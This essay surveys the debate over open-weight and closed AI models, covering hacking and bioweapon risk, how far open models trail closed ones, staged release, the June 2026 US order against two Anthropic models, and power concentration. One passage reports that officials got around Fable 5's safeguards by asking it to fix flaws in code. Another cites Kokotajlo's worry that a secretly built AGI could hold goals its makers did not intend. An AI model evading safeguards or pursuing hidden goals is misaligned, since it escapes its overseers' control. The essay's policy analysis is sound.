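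GLM-5.3 has probably made some attacks easier for people with moderate skill. Defenders can use the same model to find flaws in their own software and can usually repair a flaw within days or weeks. Nobody yet knows how often people have attacked successfully with the model, or how well it performs against a company whose staff are watching for attacks. AISI's simulated networks, for example, have no active defenders.

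### Biological attacks

Amodei's example from biology has the same structure, but defence is much harder. In it, a person without much training uses a model to help make a virus that could cause a pandemic. She could already read textbooks and papers, or ask a closed model, though its safeguards might stop her. She would still need materials and laboratory skill, and a model can supply only some of the skill.

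Amodei worries that a sufficiently capable model could let people quickly turn a virus into a weapon using widely available materials. A defence could take years even in the best case. He cites Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that hurried Covid vaccines into production. No government can vaccinate everyone as quickly as a software company can send out a repair, so publishing the same model for defenders wouldn't offset the advantage it gives attackers.

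There is little public evidence about what open models add. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's safeguards blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than those of the American models it used for comparison. That measures how often the model answers, but its answers may not help a beginner succeed. Results on hacking can't supply the missing evidence, since AISI warns against using its tests to judge other abilities.

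The case for withholding weights is more speculative in biology than in cybersecurity, but a mistake could be far worse, which makes testing before release more valuable. Software companies can respond after a release that helps attackers break into browsers, but there may be no good response to one that helps someone start a pandemic.

### How far open models trail closed ones

Analysts usually measure the lag between open and closed models in time. They find the first closed model that scored at least as high as an open-weight model on a set of tests, then subtract the closed model's release date from the open model's. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) uses this method. For example, GLM-5.2 scored 51 on an index of general ability, a level GPT-5.4 had reached 3.4 months earlier. The best closed model at the time, Claude Fable 5, scored 60, so GLM-5.2 was also nine points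 behind.

Epoch AI finds that the best open-weight models have trailed closed ones by four months on average since January 2026, and Mozilla's report also puts the lag at about four months. The average gap on Epoch's own index is eight points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the gap had widened slightly since October 2025.

The lag varies with the skill and the model:

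| Estimate | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | general ability | 4 months on average |
| AISI, mid-2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro on hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | understanding photos of furniture assembly | about 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 on hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro on general ability | 93 days |

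The dates and the furniture result come from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, and the October figure comes from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

AISI's study shows that a model's lag behind the best models can depend on the task. AISI gave each model up to five attempts at 70 short hacking tasks, and GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best models from four months earlier. On a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 only matched Opus 4.5, which had come out almost seven months earlier. AISI puts less weight on the long attacks because it had fewer of them. It also did little to improve the open models' performance, so its estimates may slightly understate their abilities.

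AISI found that the lag in hacking, which was six to ten months through most of 2025, had narrowed. Epoch found that the lag in general ability had widened slightly. Both results can be right, because Z.ai and other companies can train models specifically for hacking. Cloutier and colleagues think it is a mistake to compare models from different years using a single set of tests, because every benchmark reflects the period in which it was made. Old models all score near the bottom of a hard modern test, so the measured gaps between them are unreliable.

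Defenders can't always use a closed model as soon as it comes out. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, and Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 around the end of August. If the two models are as similar as Fasano and colleagues found, the organisations in Project Glasswing had a little less than five months with a model that good before GLM-5.3's weights were public. Companies outside the programme had less time, or none.

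### When a lag gives defenders time

Suppose defenders get a powerful closed model four months before an open-weight model catches up with it. A company that needs one month to find its most serious flaws and two months to repair them will finish with a month to spare. But if it installs repairs only once a year, it could remain exposed for eight months after attackers get the open-weight model. The head start is useful only if it lasts longer than the time needed to find and repair the flaws.

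The Firefox experiment shows one way defenders can lose their head start. Attackers can learn where to look from a published fix, and GLM-5.3's fastest attack took 12 hours. A four-month head start doesn't protect users in the days between when a fix is published and when they install it. The researchers recommended keeping fixes private until they are ready to install, and delivering them faster. Companies that don't publish their code aren't entirely safe either, because Anthropic has shown that Mythos can work out fixes from Windows programs without the source code.

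A lag also doesn't help people who can't use the closed model. A volunteer who maintains a widely used library may never be invited to a programme like Project Glasswing, and the first model she can use to check her code may be the one attackers download the same day. Finding flaws faster can also overwhelm the people who fix them. During Black October the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the specialists who respond to attacks were under strain, although Lambert took this as a sign that the system was working.

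In biology, the lag would have to last for years to allow a new vaccine, and all current estimates are far shorter. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, thinks time has run out in cybersecurity too. In his reading, the intelligence alliance of the US, UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand no longer believes that anyone can keep powerful hacking abilities in friendly hands. If he is right, a company can still gain time for repairs by withholding its weights, but it should plan for everyone eventually having a similar model.

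### Recipes, staged release and service access

A complete training recipe is the closest thing to a reproducible tutorial for weights. Ai2's Olmo and Andrej Karpathy's GPT-2 lessons both include one, along with the code. A developer could instead explain the whole method and withhold the files, as the tutorial proposal suggests.

The cost of the chips would then limit copying of a large model, as predicted in the proposal. An amateur criminal almost certainly couldn't follow the recipe, but a rich company or a government could, so a recipe is a poor way to keep a model from a hostile state. It also does little for a small business or a university that needs a working model, and it protects less as training gets cheaper.

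Developers can also delay releasing the weights, as OpenAI did with GPT-2 in 2019 and Z.ai did with GLM-5.3. Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters that Z.ai said it would publish the weights after about two weeks, once it had finished security assessments and strengthened the safeguards. It gave selected partners access first, and said that only verified users would get the most sensitive hacking functions, through a "trusted access" programme. Gabriel Wagner, a researcher at the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI, thought this was the first time a Chinese laboratory had publicly given safety as its reason for delaying weights.

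Two weeks is enough time to run tests, but a short head start for anyone who has to repair software. The trusted access programme also depended on Z.ai's control of the model. After publishing the weights, Z.ai could check the identity of its own customers but not of people who ran the model elsewhere. A staged release works best when the developer is willing to stop before the last stage if the tests go badly.

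A developer can avoid that last stage by keeping the weights and letting users send requests over the internet. Anthropic restricts its strongest hacking models this way, so it can give a bank's security team more freedom than an anonymous customer. But users have to trust the developer with their data, pay its prices and accept any changes it makes.

| Policy | What outsiders get | Can the developer take it back? | What limits its spread |
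|---|---|---|---|
| Training recipe | the method | no | the cost of training |
| Staged release | limited access, then the weights | only before the weights come out | the delay |
| Service access | the model's answers | yes | the developer's rules |
| Open weights | the finished model | no | the cost of running it |

People who follow a tutorial understand the system and own what they build, but they have to build it themselves. Customers of a service can use the finished system immediately, but they own nothing and learn little about how it works. Newsroom America's *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk* (2026) cites Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute, who thinks the clearest argument for open models is that they prevent a mass concentration of power. Neither a service nor a tutorial does this as well.

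Developers who withhold their weights, code and methods and offer only a service can't fully prevent others from rebuilding their models either, because a competitor may learn a great deal as a customer. In *distillation*, someone collects a model's answers and uses them to train another model, which takes much less computing power than training from scratch. Amodei thinks distillation has helped bring Chinese models within a few months of American ones, and he wants the government to act against industrial-scale distillation. The open letter's signatories defend distillation as an ordinary way to improve models, but they agree that unlawful extraction from closed models calls for targeted legal and commercial measures.

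## Who can build and control powerful systems

People who say that open models spread power can mean the power to use a system, to build or change one, or to decide what other people may do with it. A hospital that pays for Claude can use it but can't build its own Claude, and Anthropic can change the model, refuse certain requests or cut off the hospital's access.

| Policy | Who can use the system? | Who can build or change it? | Who decides what others may do? |
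|---|---|---|---|
| Open source | anyone with the hardware | anyone with the skill, plus enough chips if a model needs retraining | almost nobody, beyond the terms of the licence |
| Open weights | anyone with the hardware, and customers of hosting companies | anyone can fine-tune it, but few can build another | hosting companies, for their own customers |
| Tutorial, files withheld | viewers who rebuild it, and the builder's customers | viewers who finish the tutorial | the builder for the original, each viewer for her own version |
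| Closed access | approved customers | the developer | the developer, and any government that can give it orders |

The Open Source Initiative defends the freedoms to use, study, modify and share a system. Together, these give more people the power to use the system, build their own and decide who else gets it. Because anyone may share the system, the original builder can't control who has it. Open weights give people a working model but not the means to make another. With a tutorial, viewers have to learn to build the system before they can use it, and those who give up halfway learn something but don't end up with a system.

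### The June 2026 withdrawal

The developer of a closed model shares control of it with its home government. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The Commerce Department used export controls, which normally keep sensitive technology from foreigners (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). The order covered foreigners living in the US, including Anthropic employees. Anthropic said it had to switch off both models for everyone to be sure of complying (*Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, 2026).

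Anthropic complained that the government's letter gave no details of the danger. The company understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards, which amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. Anthropic said the flaws in the demonstration were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them too, though it had an obvious interest in playing down the problem. It still thinks the government should be able to block unsafe releases, under a law with fair and transparent procedures.

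The controls lasted less than three weeks. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the department lifted them after Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on procedures for future models. The department can impose them again if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its promises. OpenAI had limited GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request and waited until July for clearance to release it widely.

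An executive order of 2 June said it did not create a licensing system for new models. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an article by Adam Conner for the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues that the administration created one anyway. Conner accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate, but he objects to the secrecy because a president could give one party's national committee, and not the other's, early access to a model before an election. The government still had not published its framework when Conner (2026) wrote *The Many Open Questions* in October.

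No official could have withdrawn an open-weight model this way. Developers lose control of weights when they publish them, so export controls can work only at certain points in the supply chain, as Khawam (2026) explains in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*. *Open Models, Closed Minds* (Stout, 2026) adds that US export rules generally don't cover software that anyone can download. A government could still put pressure on companies that sell chips or host models. Some European lawmakers described Washington's power over Anthropic's models as a "kill switch", according to Sobhan. A European company avoids that risk if it runs Kimi K3 on its own computers, but might not if it rents computers from an American company.

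### Openness and the race to build advanced AI

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), the philosopher Nick Bostrom made an early attempt to work out who would gain power if AI developers shared their work. He mostly used "openness" to mean publishing source code and research as promptly as possible. He wrote before the debate over the weights of large language models, so his analysis fits code and tutorials better than weights.

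Bostrom considered the control problem, which is how to make very advanced AI do what its designers intend, and the political problem, which is how to ensure that whoever has such AI uses it for the common good. Openness helps with part of the political problem, because a small group is less likely to monopolise the benefits of AI if everyone has the same algorithms. Elon Musk gave this reason for helping to found OpenAI, saying that the best defence against misuse was "to empower as many people as possible to have AI".

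But sharing algorithms also makes the race closer, since developers then differ mainly in their data and computing power. Suppose that the leading developer needs six months to add a safety mechanism after the rest of its system works. If it is a year ahead, it can stop and do the work, but if it is only a month ahead, stopping means losing the lead, perhaps to somebody less careful. A developer with a small lead would also lose it by using a safety mechanism that makes its system run a hundred times slower.

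Bostrom also expected that in a large enough group of developers, at least one would go ahead without adequate safeguards. For example, if each developer independently has a 5% chance of doing so, the chance that at least one of *n* developers does is 1 − 0.95ⁿ. That is about 14% with three developers and 79% with thirty.

Open models now trail closed ones by about four months, which is shorter than the pause in Bostrom's example. If the leading laboratories stopped for six months, open developers could probably match the closed models now on sale. They might progress more slowly than usual, though, if they had no new closed models to learn from. Artzi points out in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* that if the accusations of distillation are true, the closed companies have been paying much of the cost of open models.

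It isn't clear that openness takes power away from people who already have it. Anyone with money can buy computing power, so if everyone has the algorithms, rich companies and governments have the advantage. But if only one good idea is missing, a small group could add it to everybody else's published work and win. Bostrom couldn't say which effect would be larger, because he didn't know whether hardware or ideas would be the bottleneck. Hardware is scarce at present, which favours the rich.

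He also doubted that a large number of AI systems would keep each other in check, since systems built from the same public code may share a fault. If a new technology made attacking much easier than defending, giving more people access to it would make its use more likely. Overall, he thought openness was good in the near term, but that sharing code and science could be dangerous in the last stages of building advanced AI. He favoured sharing safety techniques throughout.

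In a message from OpenAI's early years, quoted by Willison, co-founder Ilya Sutskever worried that publishing everything would help "someone unscrupulous with access to overwhelming amount of hardware" to build an unsafe AI. He thought publishing was the right policy in the short term, partly because it helped with recruitment, but that OpenAI should share less as it got closer to its goal. He took the "Open" in its name to mean that everyone should benefit from AI once it was built, and did not think this required OpenAI to share the science.

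Sutskever was offering the public the benefits of AI without the power to build it or to decide how others use it. Bostrom had identified a weakness in such plans. A developer that shares its work now but can stop whenever it likes has not made a credible promise to share advanced AI later, so the public has to trust that it will still want to.

### Building advanced AI in secret

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, used to think that openness would cause a dangerous race, but his 2025 essay, *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, explains why he changed his mind. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task. Kokotajlo expects a company that builds it to keep it secret for months, for fear of a public backlash, faster rivals or a shutdown. Only a few dozen people would then check whether the system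 was trustworthy, and a similarly small group of executives and officials would decide which warnings to take seriously.

He thinks the most likely result is a system whose goals differ from the ones its makers believe they gave it. If they did get the goals right, those few people would have unprecedented power and could even use the system to take over the government. He used to think the answer was to make sure good people built AGI first, but he now expects that even good people would be tempted to abuse it.

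Kokotajlo is less worried than he used to be that openness will cause a race, because he thinks rivals are already going as fast as they can. He also expects China's government to find out about any secret American project. He points out that the Manhattan Project kept the atomic bomb secret from Congress but not from the Soviet Union.

Kokotajlo doesn't want companies to publish the weights, because terrorists could use them. He suggests that companies publish test results for their internal models and their reasons for thinking the models safe, and let at least ten thousand outside researchers study the models through a monitored service. Many more people would then look for faults, but the developer would still control the system. A commenter on his essay objected that informing the public would not give people any say over the system's goals. The commenter expected that if the developers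 told the US president everything, he would take control himself. That is a good objection to the plan as a way of spreading power, though the extra researchers could still make the system safer.

The leading laboratories already keep their best models to themselves. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), citing more than two dozen sources, reports that both companies have models far more powerful than the ones they sell. It also reports that an Anthropic mathematician used one of them to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a problem more than 150 years old. Many employees no longer believe that their companies can release such models safely, and part of the debate is whether to keep future ones for internal use only.

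Keeping the models internal would keep them away from criminals, but then only the companies could use them, including to build even better models. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and said the company might slow down or hold back. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases.

The companies have published some of these models' results, so the models aren't secret in the way Kokotajlo feared. But they do affect how far behind the public is. In 2025 Kokotajlo guessed that laboratories usually announced a capability three to nine months after developing it. If that is still true, and open models are four months behind the public closed ones, then open models trail the laboratories' best models by seven to 13 months.

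### Open models a year or two behind

The AI researcher Richard Ngo takes a position between full openness and closed development. He strongly favours open source by default, because it has driven technical progress for decades and has helped safety researchers study how models work. But he expects AI to lead to new weapons of mass destruction, and it is hard to make human bodies less vulnerable. He would therefore like open models to be a year or two behind the frontier, so that the world has time to evaluate and prepare for big risks. When he wrote this, open models were about that far behind.

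Models with published weights no longer trail the leading models by a year or two. A developer whose model was four months behind would have to hold back the weights for another eight months to restore a one-year lag, or 20 months to restore a two-year lag, and few people would still want the model by then. Z.ai planned to wait only about two weeks before publishing the weights of GLM-5.3.

Ngo had a second proposal in case open models caught up. Developers would have to wait a fixed period before publishing weights, and meanwhile others could use the model, perhaps through a service, to improve their defences. He wanted the period fixed because bureaucracy and special interests could otherwise drag the process out. The proposal still makes sense, but the best open-weight models are Chinese, so an American law would not bind the developers it was most needed for.

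The laboratories' unreleased models don't serve the purpose of the gap that Ngo wanted. A bank can't prepare for a model's attacks by testing its systems against the model if it never leaves the laboratory.

Ngo also thinks people worry too much about terrorists compared with hostile states. He gives the example of North Korea becoming able to kill billions of people. A state like that could easily pay someone to follow a tutorial.

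### Whether effort puts systems in better hands

Defenders of the tutorial could argue that people who spend weeks rebuilding a system will use it more responsibly than people who download it. They would at least understand it better. There would also be fewer of them, so it would be easier to talk to them about the risks. Connor Leahy spent about 200 hours rebuilding GPT-2, and a conversation persuaded him not to publish the result. But the Brown students who rebuilt it put their version online.

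People who finish a long tutorial tend to have skill, spare time and money, and to want the system badly, but they don't necessarily have good intentions. A fraudster who expects to make money from a system may be more willing to finish the tutorial than a curious hobbyist. In an invented example, 100,000 people want a system, and 100 of them are malicious. When they work by hand, 1% of the harmless people and 10% of the malicious ones finish the tutorial. When they use a coding agent, half of each group finishes.

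| | Harmless people | Malicious people | Malicious share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Want the system | 99,900 | 100 | 0.1% |
| Rebuild it by hand | 999 | 10 | 1% |
| Rebuild it with a coding agent | 49,950 | 50 | 0.1% |

When people work by hand, the effort stops 90 of the 100 malicious people from getting the system, which could prevent a lot of harm. But although fewer people get the system overall, those who do are ten times as likely to be malicious. If malicious people were lazier than hobbyists, the tutorial would make that likelihood lower instead, but there is no particular reason to expect that. With a coding agent, the effort stops only 50 of the malicious people, so five times as many of them get the system.

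Agents already supply much of the skill needed to rebuild a program. *Open Source Is Not a Virtue*, a blog post by the software company Mozilla.ai, says that most teams used to have limited use for source code because they lacked the time or expertise to change complex programs, and that coding agents have changed this. Mozilla.ai sells AI software, so it has reason to make this claim, but agents' results at rebuilding programs also support it.

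When building an AI system takes less skill, who can build one depends more on money. The unscrupulous person in Sutskever's message already had plenty of hardware, so the effort of working through a tutorial is more likely to stop somebody with a full-time job and a slow laptop. *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom*, in the *Journal of Democracy*, presents open weights as the only thing that lets activists fight authoritarianism. That is an exaggeration, and authoritarian governments can download the same models. But a tutorial would suit activists even less than open weights do, because a government has far more engineers to follow it.

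Bostrom noted that copying an idea takes time and effort even when nobody forbids it, so the person who had the idea may have a short monopoly. This gives builders some hope of profiting from a system they have explained in public, but it is no reason for anyone else to think that the system will end up with responsible people.

### Who gains when models are open

Open weights let more people use AI, but somebody still has to pay to run the model, and an open one isn't always cheaper. Ben Thompson, in Stratechery's *Who's Afraid of Chinese Models?*, compares Kimi K3, which cost $15 per million tokens (pieces of words) of output, with GPT-5.6 Sol, which cost $30. But Kimi reportedly uses significantly more tokens per task, and if it used twice as many, the output would cost the same.

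Thompson suspects that Anthropic and OpenAI have some of the lowest running costs for a given level of ability, partly because they serve so many customers. They can also use data from those customers to improve their next models. Open models have less of this advantage because, according to *If open source is to win, it must go public* (2025), users' questions and feedback remain scattered among the many organisations that run their own copies.

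The difference in income is even larger. Tech Policy Press' *Is Open Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?* cites Mozilla figures that open models account for about a third of the world's AI work but only about 4% of the income. Closed models therefore earn about 12 times as much for the same amount of work. This is good for users of open models, but it leaves the closed companies with much more to spend on building the next model. Andy Konwinski wants to close this gap with a research commons shared by universities, industry and public bodies. He accepts, in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* (2026), that the commons would need computing power on the scale of the leading laboratories, because frontier research is now too large for any single university.

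Control also depends on the harness. Mozilla argues that the harness now matters more than the model, because it determines what an AI system can see, remember and do. Users approve up to 93% of agents' requests by default, so in practice they leave most decisions to whoever designed the harness. They also tend to keep using the harness they started with, as Stratechery notes about users of Claude Code and Codex. Someone who uses an open-weight model inside a company's closed harness may therefore have little control over it.

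Open standards can make it easier for people to replace one part of a system without losing the rest. O'Reilly's *Why Open Source Matters for AI* gives the example of Anthropic's Model Context Protocol.

Many harnesses are small enough to teach, so a tutorial can help too. If LetItDo's maker published one, a viewer could build her own voice agent, decide which messages it may read and switch to another model if her supplier cut her off. She would have more control than a customer who used the original app with an open-weight model.

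Kelkar (2026) argues in *The open-weight AI movement can learn a lot* that the open source movement set out to free computer users but freed developers instead. In the early decades of computing, users and developers were often the same people. A laboratory that bought a computer usually wrote or modified its own programs, and manufacturers often supplied the source code. Bell Labs licensed its Unix operating system to universities for $150 to $800, and researchers there changed it to suit their work. Most people who use computers today can't program, so they gain much less from permission to change the code.

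Kelkar doesn't think anybody betrayed the movement's ideals, but thinks supporters of open AI should decide whom they want to free. The computer scientist Ben Recht, for example, wants researchers to be able to work independently of the large laboratories. Researchers could gain that independence without giving ordinary people any more control over the AI they use.

Coding agents may make Kelkar's distinction less important. A user who can't program can ask an agent to change an open harness for her, which puts her in a similar position to those early laboratories. But she would still have to pay for the chips to have an agent retrain a large model. If the agent is closed, its developer can also forbid some of the changes she wants, as Anthropic did when it stopped Claude Code from recreating existing games.

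### Ball's warning about state control

Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who is now OpenAI's head of strategic futures, thinks open weights could eventually put the state in charge of AI. In July 2026, after Moonshot introduced Kimi K3, he wrote that a world dominated by open-weight models could lead to "full AI communism", which he called "a dystopian hellscape", as Scientific American reported. He reasons that companies will invest less in advanced models if anyone can download a similar one for free, and that the state would then have to provide AI as public infrastructure.

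Stout replies that the state doesn't have to provide something just because everyone can use it for free. Private companies and volunteers supply open source software, and businesses make money from products built on it. Linux, for example, became the foundation of Android and much of cloud computing. Stout also accuses Ball of inconsistency. If the most advanced models remain valuable, companies will keep investing in them, and if customers prefer the free ones, that is ordinary competition.

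That second argument is incomplete, because an advanced model can be very valuable for a short time. Suppose a model costs $1 billion to train and its developer can charge extra only until an open model catches up. To recover the money, the developer has to earn about $83 million a month above running costs if its lead lasts 12 months, and $250 million a month if it lasts four. So open models could discourage investment even while customers pay high prices for the best closed ones. There is little sign of this so far. Stratechery describes a market in which customers want more computing from Anthropic and OpenAI than the companies can supply.

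*The Arguments Against Open Source AI are Very Bad* (Bedor, 2026) lists several kinds of companies, besides chip makers such as Nvidia, that have their own reasons to pay for open models. Start-ups can give a model away and sell related services. Google and Meta might support free models that carry no ads, to stop OpenAI from building a rival advertising business.

These companies might stop paying if their interests changed, and training a model costs far more than most open source projects. *If open source is to win, it must go public* argues that open source AI won't give people broad access unless public institutions intervene. That partly supports Ball's prediction that the state would have a larger role, although the paper presents that role as desirable. But the state could take a larger role without having a monopoly, since public laboratories could exist alongside private ones.

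Closed models have already made it easier for governments to decide which AI people can use. In June 2026, the US government got two models removed worldwide by sending one letter to one company. Bostrom wrote in 2017 that publishing code and research might make it harder for a government to take over AI, because more organisations in more countries would be developing it. He thought that publishing what AI systems can do might have the opposite effect, by showing officials when and where to step in. Kokotajlo wants companies to publish this information about capabilities, and he recommends transparency proposals that he wrote with Ball.
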